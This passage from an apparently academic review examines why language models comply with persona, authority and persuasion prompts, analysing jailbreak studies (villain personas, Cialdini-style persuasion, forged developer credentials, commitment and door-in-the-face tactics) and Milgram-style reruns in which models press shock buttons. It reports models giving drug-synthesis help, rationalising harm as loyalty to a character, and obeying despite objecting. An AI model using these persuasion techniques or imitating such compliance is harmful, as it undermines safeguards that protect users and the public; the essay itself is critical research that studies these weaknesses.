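A model that learned this way would copy what people write about obedience, which doesn't always match how people behave. The Yale students greatly underestimated obedience in Milgram's experiment, and textbooks exaggerate the effect of the university's prestige. A model might therefore respond to a famous institution's name more strongly than real people do.

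In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for learned deference with harmless instructions that contradicted each other, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five. They attributed the two instructions to a CEO and an intern, an article in *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority. When GPT-4o-mini obeyed exactly one of the two, it chose the CEO's 70% of the time, the *Nature* article's 73% and the majority's 78%. When a system message conflicted with a user message, it followed the system message only 47.5% of the time. The researchers suggest that models absorb social ranks from pre-training, and that these ranks can influence models more than the ones developers add later.

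The other two models tested this way give the idea less support. Because the researchers swapped which instruction came from the CEO, a model that ignored rank would score about 50%. Qwen-7B scored 54%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32%, so it followed the intern about twice as often as the CEO. Only the majority's opinion clearly influenced all three models. The comparison with system messages is also uneven, because the user message contained the task itself as well as one of the instructions. These were also 2024 models choosing between formats, so the results may not show much about how a current model treats a safety rule.

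Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, had two copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, rate film reviews, see each other's ratings and decide whether to revise their own. When Barkett introduced one copy as a senior expert and team leader and the other as a junior trainee, the trainee moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials, while the leader did so in 24%. Because these labels combined expertise with rank, the result can't show whether the trainee deferred to an expert or to whoever was in charge. The gap between leader and trainee disappeared when Barkett paired two different models and gave the higher status to the weaker one, with both deferring in about 75% of trials.

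### Simulating a character

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot as playing whatever character the conversation so far implies. The developer's opening text briefly describes a helpful assistant, but whatever the user adds can extend or overwrite that description. The training text also contains many other characters, from novels, screenplays and interviews. A user can therefore steer the chatbot into a role its designers never intended, sometimes without meaning to.

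They compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre rather than an actor who has studied a part. A person playing twenty questions thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model asked to do the same gives answers that fit its earlier ones, but if it generates the final answer again, it may name a different object. The model likewise keeps open a range of characters that fit the text. An instruction to speak as a butler leaves both discreet and indiscreet butlers possible, and adding the word "gossipy" rules out most of the discreet ones. This would explain why a persona prompt might have little effect unless it includes a description of how the character behaves.

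Without a persona prompt, the Assistant character answers the editor, and the model predicts what a helpful professional would tell her. The answer should then depend on what the Assistant believes about the caller.

A person playing a role may object to it, as Guard 7 did at Stanford. Shanahan and colleagues, who were mainly discussing models before post-training, think there is nobody behind a chatbot's role who could object, because the role-play goes "all the way down". In their view, a jailbreak that produces abuse shows that the model can play an abusive character, but it doesn't expose a true self.

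That may be too simple for post-trained models. Marks and colleagues discuss the possibility that one character plays another. If so, the Assistant could be playing the butler, and its own values could show through. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models play characters in worlds built from books and scripts, and compared each choice with what the same model produced without the persona. In about three out of four choices, the model's default was already something the character would accept. When the two differed, the model was more cautious than the character would have been.

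Some refusals don't seem to depend on the Assistant persona. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a numbered list of steps for making a biological weapon, with no user or Assistant in the text, and the model always changed the subject. For the most extreme requests, then, replacing the Assistant with another character, such as a butler, may not be enough to make the model comply.

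### Ranked messages and forged credentials

Developers also train models to rank messages by source. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, because a line on a web page could override the developer's instructions. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put system messages first, then user messages, then text from tools such as web search. The model learned to follow a lower-ranked message that was compatible with a higher one, such as a request to reply in Spanish. When the two conflicted, they mostly trained it to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked message, or to refuse if that wasn't possible.

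Wallace and colleagues' model was supposed to act as if it had never received a lower-ranking instruction that conflicted with a higher-ranking one. The ranking resembles a military chain of command, but a soldier who disobeys a sergeant on a general's orders still has to face the sergeant.

If a model applied the ranking perfectly, the editor's claim would have no effect by itself, since she and the stranger both send user messages. It would matter only if a higher-ranked message gave editors special treatment. If the developer has written that the novel's editor may know the ending, a model that believes a false claim and reveals the ending is applying a sensible rule to false information. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) makes a similar distinction for text that comes from tools. A developer can tell a model to obey a permission checker that the system has authenticated, but a document doesn't gain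 authority from a claim in its text that it contains an official decision.

A user can also forge the source by formatting a message to look like the developer's. Better checking would stop both kinds of forgery, but it wouldn't help a clerk who knows the caller has no right to the name and complies only out of fear.

Wallace and colleagues' training improved resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, even though they had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data. The model also began to refuse or ignore some harmless requests, so part of the improvement may have come from general caution.

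Later models differ in how well they have learned the ranking. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models on conflicts between system and user messages. When the user's message used jailbreak-style wording, two Llama models almost never followed the system message, but three models that generally followed the ranking showed no comparable drop. Tone still affected one of those three, gpt-oss-20b, which followed the system message 27 percentage points more often when that message sounded authoritative. Models may even process message rank and social rank separately, since Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, found that one small Llama model represents the two kinds of conflict differently.

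### Continuing the pattern

A model that sees several questions, each followed by a certain kind of answer, tends to answer the next one the same way. Shanahan and colleagues call this carrying on "in the same vein". It also happens within a single reply, as in Wei and colleagues' attack, where the prompt tells the model to start with a cheerful opening and the rest of the reply tends to follow from it.

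Gradual commitment is one proposed explanation for why people obeyed in Milgram's experiment. Meincke and colleagues found that models were much more likely to answer a restricted question if they had already answered a milder one, and interpret this as commitment. But the milder answer also stays in the conversation as an example the model can follow. The control conversation in the comparison they show had no earlier exchange, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

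People feel bound by their own past actions. A model receives its earlier replies as text, so a reply that an experimenter wrote and inserted could have the same effect as one the model produced.

If the editor and the stranger each ask for the name in their first message, there is no pattern to continue, so this explanation predicts no difference between them. The editor would be more likely to get the name only if she had first asked harmless questions about the novel and received answers.

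### Changing one detail at a time

Each explanation makes a prediction that an experimenter could test by changing something about the editor's request.

| Change | Explanation it tests | What that explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger gives an equally good reason for needing the name | Competing objectives | The reason works about as well as the editor's title |
| The caller says she is a dentist | Gaps in refusal training | She gets the name as often as the editor, if the training covered neither |
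| The experimenter uses the model as it was before post-training | Deference learned from text | An answer is already more probable after the editor's request than after the stranger's |
| The story reveals that the editor is an impostor, but the character who answers doesn't know | Character simulation | The character still tells her |
| The developer's message says that the editor may know the ending | Trained ranking | The claim to be the editor starts to matter, having had no effect before |
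| The earlier answers in the conversation come from a different speaker | Pattern continuation | They raise compliance as much as the model's own answers would |

The impostor test works because a model can keep track of what different characters know. If the model acted on everything in the prompt, it would withhold the name as soon as the story revealed that the caller was an impostor. A model predicting a character who doesn't know this should have the character give the name, as a novelist would.

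Some results would fit more than one explanation. A model that has learned human deference thoroughly will have learned that some people defer more than others, which makes learned deference hard to distinguish from character simulation. If the model gives the dentist the name, the refusal training may not have covered dentists, or the Assistant may be a character who trusts everybody. An experimenter would need to run several of these tests on the same model.

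Neither the ranking of messages nor a pattern of earlier answers can explain the difference between the stranger and the famous expert in Meincke and colleagues' comparison, because both requests came in a single user message with no earlier exchange. The other explanations all fit the result. A chemistry student would probably answer a great chemist, people in books seldom turn great chemists away, and refusal training presumably included few requests from Nobel laureates.

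### Is human compliance any different?

People also learn to comply. Children learn over years that they benefit from doing what teachers and doctors tell them, and the nurses in Hofling's study may have followed a doctor's order largely out of habit. If human obedience is also learned, we can't distinguish it from a model's compliance by saying that the model only follows patterns in its training.

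This objection is correct about where the behaviour comes from, but two learned habits can still depend on different things. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 30 short descriptions of good or bad behaviour, so that the meaning changed much more than the wording. For example, somebody cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" became somebody cutting it off "to shave him". People's average moral rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, where negative numbers mean the act is wrong, while GPT-4o-mini's rating hardly moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. The researchers argue that we should expect models to generalise to similar wording, but not necessarily to similar meaning.

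GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a current model might easily distinguish shaming from shaving, but the method is still useful. For example, a caller who says she is the editor's neighbour uses almost the same words as the editor but has no right to know the ending. The clerk would refuse her, while a model that responded mainly to wording would give her the ending.

A model that passed this test would understand the claim as well as the clerk does, but it could still comply for different reasons. When people learn about authority, they also learn what happens to those who refuse, so the clerk should be more careful with an editor who visits the shop every week than with one who will never contact the shop again. If a model treated both editors the same, fear of consequences would be a poor explanation of its compliance. Even if it was more careful with the regular visitor, it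 might only be predicting how a worried clerk behaves.

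## Controlled tests of persona and authority prompts

Early tests of role-play jailbreaks usually compared a bare harmful request with an elaborate prompt designed to get it answered. *Scalable And Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks For Language Models Via Persona Modulation* (Pour, Shah and colleagues, 2023) reports that steering GPT-4 into personalities willing to comply raised its rate of harmful answers from 0.23% to 42.5%. With the same prompts, Claude 2 gave harmful answers 61.0% of the time. Results like these show that an attack works but not which part of it matters. More recent experiments vary fewer things at once, as Milgram did between some versions of his experiment.

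### Seven principles of persuasion

The largest of these is the 2026 study in which Meincke and colleagues had either a stranger or a famous expert make a request. This was one of seven comparisons, each testing a principle of persuasion from the work of Robert Cialdini, a psychologist on the team. For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not.

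Every prompt asked how to make a regulated drug or chemical. The researchers chose six substances from different categories, using a trial run to exclude any that the models always refused or always explained. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason in writing before they answer. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version, for a total of 126,000. The models complied with an average of 35.3% of the control prompts and 51.3% of the persuasive ones.

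| Principle | What the persuasive version changed, in the published example | Control | Persuasive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model had already answered an easier, related question | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | The character's sister asked, instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | The prompt added that students commonly look into this | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A famous chemist asked, instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% |
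| Scarcity | The system was about to restart | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | The user praised the model's explanations | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user had copied out some notes by hand, instead of photographing them | 24% | 31% |

Compliance rose for every principle on every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. But these figures include partial answers, as Dolan (2026) explains in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*. A partial answer gave some of the chemistry but left out details such as quantities or temperatures, so the averages don't show how many more conversations produced usable instructions. And because the researchers picked borderline substances, the results don't show that persuasion would work on requests that models always refuse.

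Two of the researchers told Dolan that when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, they tend to do the opposite and compliance drops sharply. The team therefore had to adjust some of its tactics, and hid the time pressure in a long list of dull technical details. Orne had noticed something similar in people, who could try especially hard to be honest when a hint was too obvious. The study shows that a carefully worded version of each principle can raise compliance, but a clumsy appeal to authority might do nothing or backfire.

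*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether persuasion made GPT-4o mini more likely to insult the user or explain how to make a regulated drug. Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. When the researchers added three more insults and two more drugs, the average increase fell to 28 percentage points. They also tested the larger GPT-4o, which always complied even without persuasion in 12 of 49 comparisons and never complied with or without it in another 10. In the rest, persuasion raised compliance only from 23% to 33%.

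The effect seems to have weakened, but the newer study changed the models, the requests and the prompts all at once. Lennart Meincke says in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* that he would be surprised if the problem ever went away completely.

### The controls differ more than the treatments

Compliance with the seven control prompts in the 2026 study ranged from 19% to 57%, even though all seven went to the same three models and asked about the same six substances. Neutral controls should have produced similar rates, but this spread was more than twice as large as the average effect of persuasion.

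In the published examples, the control prompt for commitment contains only the question, with no character or story, and models complied with it 47% of the time. In the control prompt for authority, the model is a chemistry student, and a stranger walks up and asks the question. Models complied with that prompt 25% of the time. Replacing the stranger with the famous chemist raised compliance to 35%, still 12 points below the rate for the plain question.

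If the other prompts resembled the examples, asking directly would have worked better than using a scene with a famous chemist. The chemist did get better results than the stranger, but the scene seems to have hurt more than the chemist helped. This may be because a stranger asking a student how to make a regulated drug looks suspicious, as it would to most people. The researchers designed the study to compare prompts within each pair, so this comparison across pairs is only suggestive.

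In the pilot, the control prompts differed even more. GPT-4o mini answered the plain drug question 0.7% of the time. It answered 99.9% of the time with the control prompt for liking, which began with a compliment to human beings in general and asked for a favour. That left almost no room for improvement, and flattering the model instead did not raise the rate. Comparing only those two prompts would suggest that wording made no difference, even though the control's supposedly neutral wording accounted for nearly all of the increase over the plain question.

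In the pilot, the authority cue worked much better than the plain question. GPT-4o mini explained how to make the drug in 95.2% of conversations when the user claimed that a famous AI developer had said the model would help, but in only 4.7% when the user attributed the same assurance to someone with no knowledge of AI. This cue is closer to a typical authority cue in a jailbreak than the chemist's visit is, because the user claims that an expert approved the request. The model's position also resembles that of Hofling's nurses, who may have trusted that a doctor knew something they didn't. An AI expert, unlike someone who knows nothing about AI, could plausibly know what a model is allowed to do.

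### A chemist, a sister and a head teacher

The famous chemist in the 2026 study isn't much like Milgram's experimenter. She asks a question, but she doesn't give an order, insist when the student hesitates or offer to take responsibility. Nothing in the published example suggests she has any power over the student. The comparison therefore tests whether a model treats a prestigious person differently from a stranger, which is quite different from testing whether it obeys orders.

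The sister had about twice the chemist's effect, though she has no rank or expertise. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with one request 6% of the time for a stranger and 66% of the time for a sister. This result is hard to explain as deference to authority. It fits better with the idea that the model predicts what a character would do, since people in stories and in life tend to help their sisters and be wary of strangers.

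The evidence on social proof is mixed. Meincke and his colleague Dan Shapiro told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if a survey of people said it should, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. People usually follow others like themselves, so a model that saw itself as an AI would presumably respond more to the survey of AIs. The reported pattern makes more sense if the model has learned from human writing how people respond to other people. In the pilot, however, the social proof prompt gave the percentage of other language models that had complied. Raising that figure from 8% to 92% increased GPT-4o mini's compliance with the drug request from 1.0% to 17.5%, so claims about other AIs had some effect there.

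*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested the effect of actual rank by having two copies of a model talk to each other in unequal roles, such as a school principal and a teacher. It covered 14 pairs of roles and six models. One speaker made an unsafe request from a standard test set, which includes some requests as mild as asking for a dirty joke. Compliance was 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points higher when the superior asked the subordinate than when the subordinate asked the superior. GPT-5 complied with 7.4% of requests from superiors and 5.2% of requests from subordinates.

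These differences are small in absolute terms, but superiors got their way roughly 30% to 60% more often. Within a model family, larger models generally showed smaller gaps. Mistral's small model had a gap of 3.3 points, and its larger model had none.

The superior's rank may not have caused the difference, because swapping the roles changes both the authority cue and the persona prompt. A model playing a teacher may be more obliging than one playing a principal, whoever is asking. Having another teacher make the same request would help to separate these explanations.

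Vijjini and colleagues also found that compliance fell slightly as the conversations went on. This doesn't look like gradual commitment, one proposed explanation for why Milgram's participants continued, but the conversations didn't escalate in small steps as his experiment did.

So far, the small effect of rank is compatible with the research on people, in which legitimacy and prestige mattered less to obedience than textbooks suggest. Obedience depended most on whether the experimenter explicitly told participants to increase the shocks. Neither of these studies of models varied that. A closer test would have the superior insist after a refusal, and compare several ways of insisting.

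### After an answer and after a refusal

Commitment had the largest effect in both of Meincke and colleagues' studies. In the 2026 version, the model had first answered a question about an easier, related substance, so it may have been continuing a pattern rather than trying to be consistent.

In the published examples of the reciprocity prompts, the user supplies instructions for the same easier substance in both versions, as a photograph or a handwritten copy. Compliance was 24% and 31%, below the 47% for the plain question. These prompts weren't designed to test the effect of an earlier answer, but they suggest that related instructions from the user are not enough to raise compliance. It seems to matter that the earlier answer is presented as the model's own, or that it follows a question, as the next answer will.

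This doesn't show that the model felt committed, because a program that continues patterns could also learn that the Assistant's previous replies predict its next one better than the user's notes do.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine models for a mildly awkward opinion about which institution of a given kind deserved a particular criticism. When the models first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic, all nine became less likely to give the opinion, by an average of 17.8 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 29.8% to 0.3%. Having just been helpful evidently doesn't make a model more obliging, so the earlier answer in the commitment test probably has to resemble the next one to increase compliance.

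Jordan mainly wanted to test the door-in-the-face technique, which Meincke and colleagues had left out. In this technique, someone makes a large request, lets the other person refuse it, and then asks for something smaller. In Cialdini's original experiment, this raised agreement with the smaller request from 16.7% to 50.0%. Later reviews found a reliable but small effect, and a 2021 replication succeeded.

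Jordan's large request was to rank every institution of that kind and declare the ranking objectively correct. Claude Opus 5 gave the single opinion 65.8% of the time after refusing the large request, compared with 29.3% when Jordan asked for the opinion directly. Three other Claude models also complied more often. But compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it also fell for GPT-5.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

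| Model | Asked directly | After refusing the larger request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

Meincke and colleagues take the agreement between three companies' models as a sign that "parahuman" behaviour is a general property of language models. Jordan tested the same three models and found that the door-in-the-face technique clearly backfired on one and made no reliable difference to the other two. So a model can respond to seven techniques as people do, but not to an eighth. Researchers need at least to check each technique on each model before assuming it carries over.

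The one consistent likeness between the models and people was that all nine models were more willing to comply after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing something unrelated. In people, too, the smaller request has to look like a concession to have this effect. After refusing any request, several models became more guarded, while Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 became more willing even when the refused request was on another subject.

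These were harmless opinions, and the technique did not work as a jailbreak. When Jordan tried it on requests that the models had refused in standard tests, most of them for something usable such as instructions or code, no model became significantly more willing to comply. Changing the requests worked far better. Jordan rewrote 265 of them to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and the models answered 263 every time.

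### Heroes and villains

Meincke and colleagues' published examples use the same persona in both halves of each pair, so the results don't measure the effect of a persona. Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) varied the persona in *Knowing-but-Doing*. They used 80 fictional characters, 20 from each of four moral levels: paragons such as Superman, flawed but good characters such as Sherlock Holmes, egoists such as Han Solo, and villains such as Voldemort. They matched each character with five harmful tasks that suited it, for 400 cases in total.

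Each model received the tasks in three forms: alone, with a persona prompt, and with a persona prompt and the task rewritten as a scene from the character's life. Comparing the first two forms gives the effect of the persona, and comparing the last two gives the effect of scenario framing. The table shows attack success rates for the two models the researchers analysed this way.

| Persona | Qwen3-32b: persona only | Qwen3-32b: persona and scene | DeepSeek-v3.2: persona only | DeepSeek-v3.2: persona and scene |
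|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragon | 40% | 16% | 14% | 16% |
| Flawed but good | 40% | 27% | 21% | 27% |
| Egoist | 77% | 84% | 70% | 78% |
| Villain | 90% | 86% | 75% | 84% |

Without any persona, the rates were 58% for Qwen and 46% for DeepSeek. Compared with these baselines, playing a good character made both models safer and playing a bad one made them more dangerous. Nearly all of the increase for villains came from the persona. The scene raised the villains' rate by nine points for DeepSeek and lowered it by four for Qwen. The scene's largest effect was to make Qwen's paragons refuse much more often.

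A Superman persona lowered the attack success rate in all eight models tested, which counts against the idea that role-play in general weakens refusals. The simplest explanation is that the models were predicting what each character would do, and Superman would refuse harmful requests.

Villain personas had less uniform effects. A villain persona alone raised attack success in five of the eight models, but in Llama 3.1 70B it lowered the rate from 56% to 36%, and gpt-oss-20b answered no requests as a villain. CoSER-8B, a model built for role-play, almost never complied with the bare task or with a persona alone, but it answered 40% of requests as a villain when the prompt also set a scene. The relative importance of persona and scenario therefore depends on the model, and the results in the table above shouldn't be generalized to all models.

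Differences in the tasks are unlikely to explain why villains complied more often than paragons, at least for Qwen3-32b. Qin and colleagues had matched tasks to characters, so they checked whether the model was more likely to comply with the villains' tasks regardless of persona. Without a persona, both sets of tasks had a 60% success rate. When the researchers swapped the sets, paragons still mostly refused and villains still often complied.

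All the tasks, including the versions without a persona, came from a collection of requests that already used persuasion tactics such as logical argument or pressure from an authority. The study therefore measures the effect of adding a persona to a persuasive request, and it can't show how a persona affects a plain one. It also didn't vary instructions about the form of the answer.

The sharpest rise was between flawed but good characters and egoists. With the scene included, Qwen's rate went from 27% to 84%. The model apparently complies even when the character isn't evil, as long as he breaks rules when it suits him. In the mock prisons, too, the title of guard had little effect unless people also learned that the role called for cruelty. For a famous fictional character such as Voldemort, the name alone conveys what the role calls for.

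### What models write before they comply

Four of the models produced reasoning traces, which Qin and colleagues searched for the excuses people make for doing harm. They started from the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, which lists eight ways people do harm without feeling that they have betrayed their standards. The one closest to Milgram's agentic state is displacement of responsibility, in which people tell themselves that an authority is responsible.

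Another language model judged the traces that the four models wrote when they played villains and were given a scene. On average, the model recognised that the request was harmful in 69.2% of traces, and 73.2% contained what the researchers call moral justification. The judge found displacement of responsibility in 0.0% of traces from each model. Taken at face value, this suggests that models know they are doing wrong and justify it to themselves without blaming whoever gave the order.

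The zero for displacement of responsibility is weak evidence, however. The judge's instructions, as printed in the paper, cover awareness of risk, moral justification, treating the harm as unreal because the story is fictional, and a cold or detached tone. They don't cover shifting responsibility to somebody else. The researchers report rates for all eight of Bandura's categories, so they may have used other instructions as well, but a judge given only the printed ones would probably miss displacement.

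The category of moral justification has also changed meaning. For Bandura, it means presenting harm as serving a worthy purpose, as when a soldier thinks of killing as defending his country. Qin and colleagues count a trace as moral justification if the model argues that it must comply to stay faithful to its character. Loyalty to a part is not obviously a moral purpose, and the argument sounds more like the Stanford guards' claim that they were "just playing the role", which Haney and colleagues regarded as a way of avoiding responsibility. With slightly different definitions, the same sentence in a trace could have counted as displacement.

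The averages also hide a large difference between models. The model gpt-oss-20b recognised the risk in 92.9% of its traces, and it seldom complied or offered a justification. In the other three models, the judge found loyalty to the role in about 90% to 94% of traces but awareness of risk in only 54% to 66%. For Qwen3-8b, the figures were 93.9% and 54.1%, so at least 39.8% of its traces showed loyalty to the role without awareness of risk.

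Qin and colleagues write in their introduction that 92% of successful villain jailbreaks included a justification after the model had identified the harm. If that figure covers the same cases as their tables, it can't be right, because the model recognised harm in too few of the traces. The highest share consistent with the tables is about 76%. That would still be a common pattern, but in many other cases the model may not have noticed the harm, or may have noticed it without writing it down.

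The stated reasons may not have affected whether the model complied. The researchers hid the final answers and asked a judge to predict compliance from the trace alone. The judge was right 93.5% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that traces are more than after-the-fact excuses. But a trace that ends with a plan to answer in character will predict the answer whatever led to the plan. To test the stated reasons, an experimenter would have to remove the appeal to loyalty from the trace and see whether the model still complied.

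Qin and colleagues came closer to such a test when they trained a model to recognise and reject this kind of justification. On new cases, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 25.8% to 8.6%. But the 180 training examples also showed the model how to refuse in character, so practice at refusing could explain the improvement. Attacks on the same cases succeeded 10.9% and 5.0% of the time against two models that other researchers had trained to reason about safety in general, not loyalty in particular. Targeting the justification therefore doesn't seem to have been necessary, though it may have helped the model refuse without dropping its character.

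Models that don't write reasoning traces show a similar jump, so it doesn't depend on the model writing a justification. Llama 3.1 70B's attack success rate rose from 35% with flawed but good characters to 76% with egoists.

Training could also change what a model writes without changing what it does. If training discouraged a model from writing that it was only following orders, its traces might contain no displacement of responsibility even if something like it affected the answer.

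A model's reasoning trace comes before its answer, and the answer depends on it, whereas Milgram's participants gave their reasons afterwards. But training has shaped the trace, and an experimenter can't assume that it lists the causes of the answer.

### Badly played villains

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models aren't good at playing villains. This counts against the idea that a villain persona works because the model becomes absorbed in its part, since an absorbed model should play the part well. A range of leading models played 800 characters, 200 at each of the four moral levels that Qin and colleagues later borrowed. Another language model took off points for anything out of character. The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

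The usual failing was a lack of subtlety. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 had to play two scheming rulers trying to outwit each other. It wrote a shouting match with insults and threats of violence, in which one ruler gave away a vital secret. Letting models reason first didn't help, and slightly lowered the scores for villains.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation even in fiction. This is an inference, because they didn't test the models as they were before that training. Models may also have had less practice with villains, who make up only 2.6% of the characters in the researchers' collection of scenes. But scarcity doesn't easily explain why the largest drop in quality came with egoists, who make up more than a quarter of the characters.

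Qin and colleagues found the largest jump in harmful answers at the same boundary. The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. A model can play Voldemort badly, with bluster instead of cunning, and still provide the dangerous information that the user wanted. Giving instructions may even be easier than writing a convincing manipulator, since the instructions can be the same whichever character gives them.

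Qin and colleagues scored how well models stayed in character on a scale from 0 to 1. No model averaged more than 0.39 across the four moral levels, even when given the scene to help. If these scores are right, they too show that deep absorption in the role isn't necessary, because models gave harmful answers in most of the villain cases without playing their parts well. But the scores are hard to trust, because one of the same models gets 0.95 elsewhere in the paper, in a test on a different selection of cases.

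Qin and colleagues tested whether the Qwen3-32b replies that stay closest to the character are also the ones that comply, and found that sticking to the persona predicted harmful answers moderately well. But they scored replies on whether they fit the character's values, so a villain's refusal to do harm would count as out of character, and compliance would by itself raise the score. A fairer test would score the character's voice, knowledge and motives in the lines before the harmful request, then check whether the better-played villains were more likely to comply.

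## Human social experiments rerun with models as participants

Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, included an experimenter who insisted after a refusal and a victim who complained as the harm grew, as in Milgram's original study. The tests of persuasion and rank had neither, since somebody just made a request and the model answered it.

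### Twelve buttons and five prods

Each model played Alice, who helps an experimenter test the memory of a man called Bob. A program supplied everyone else's lines. Each time Bob made a mistake, the experimenter told Alice to press the next of 12 shock buttons. (Milgram's machine had 30 switches, not the 20 buttons reported in the paper.) Bob barely noticed the first two shocks. He said "Ouch" at the fifth, called the seventh very painful, asked to stop at the ninth and didn't respond after the eleventh.

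The model had to begin each reply with a word indicating whether it would press or refuse, and could then add comments. If it refused, the experimenter used the next of five prods, the last of which was Milgram's statement that there was no other choice. If the model refused again after that, the run ended.

The researchers varied three things, which gave eight conditions. In half of the runs, the program deleted the model's comments from the conversation and kept only the record of presses and refusals. In half, the program made every other press itself and entered it as the model's own. In half, the last prod was a threat to shut the model down. Eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download, each went through every condition 30 times, for a total of 2,640 runs.

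The models pressed the last button in 800 runs, or 30%. In the table, the plain version has no deletions, inserted presses or threat. The version in the next column differs only in that the program deleted the comments.

| Model | Plain version (30 runs) | Comments deleted (30 runs) | All eight conditions (240 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | 28 | 29 | 230 |
| Gemma 3n | 15 | 30 | 202 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 20 | 183 |
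| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 18 | 74 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 7 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Mistral Small | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pihlakas and Dagohoy conclude that most models reached or approached the final shock before refusing. This conclusion describes each model's most compliant runs, since every model except Kimi K2.5 pressed the last button at least once. In the plain version, though, eight of the 11 models pressed it in at most one of 30 runs.

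The plain version's overall rate of 20% isn't comparable with Milgram's 65% either, because it comes from 11 models, not 330 people. Three of the models gave in at least half the time, and the other eight hardly ever did.

Deleting the models' comments made the biggest difference. Models reached the last button in 470 of 1,320 runs when the program deleted their comments, compared with 330 of 1,320 when it kept them. DeepSeek-V3 never reached it in the plain version but did in 18 of 30 runs with its comments deleted, although the experimenter gave the same orders. Human experiments have no equivalent, because nobody can erase a participant's memory of having objected. But developers do trim conversation history to save money, so the effect could matter in real products.

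Inserted presses raised the number of runs that reached the end from 341 to 459. They also left the model with six decisions instead of 12, so more runs would have reached the end even if the presses hadn't influenced the model. The shutdown threat made little difference, with 394 runs reaching the end without it and 406 with it.

The experimenter's insistence seems to have had little effect. The published averages imply that runs reaching the last button took only 0.85 prods each, and half of those prods went to LFM2-24B. Gemma 3n reached the end 202 times without a prod, and when it refused, no prod changed its answer. LFM2-24B best fits the familiar picture of someone who objects, is told he must continue and then does. The 11 runs that Llama 3.1 8B completed also fit, taking more than four prods each on average.

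Pihlakas and Dagohoy also report that models complied while expressing distress, "just like human subjects did in the original experiment". They saw such remarks in the logs but haven't counted them. Some models did object and then continue. In a few runs, gpt-oss-20b refused to press the first button but later pressed the last. But anyone writing Alice's part would make her sound upset, so we would expect the same remarks from a model that was only continuing the story.

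### Refusals that didn't count

In the two gpt-oss models, 32% to 62% of replies broke the required format, depending on the condition. The program ignored these replies and repeated the request up to ten times. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that most of them were refusals, though they say this still needs checking. If so, a model could refuse several times, then press once and be recorded as having obeyed.

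The program could also mistake a refusal for a press. If a reply didn't open with one of the expected words, the program searched it for "pressed" before searching for signs of refusal, so it counted "The button should not be pressed" as a press. The published results don't show how often this happened, but some of gpt-oss-20b's 183 completed runs may have been completed because the program missed a refusal. This is a hazard for companies that build automated systems on these models, but it has little to do with obedience, since Milgram's experimenter heard people refuse and tried to change their minds.

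Other reruns have lost refusals in different ways. In the Calcalist interview *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa describes a version with ChatGPT, Gemini and Kimi in which 79% of 80 runs went to 450 volts. When a model refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine being human. This changes the question from what the model would do to what it thinks a person would do, and Milgram's results with people are well known.

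Ben-Zion argues that the models knew they were doing wrong, because they later rated higher voltages as less moral than lower ones. But a model could give those ratings without having believed the shocks were real, as could anyone who has read about the experiment.

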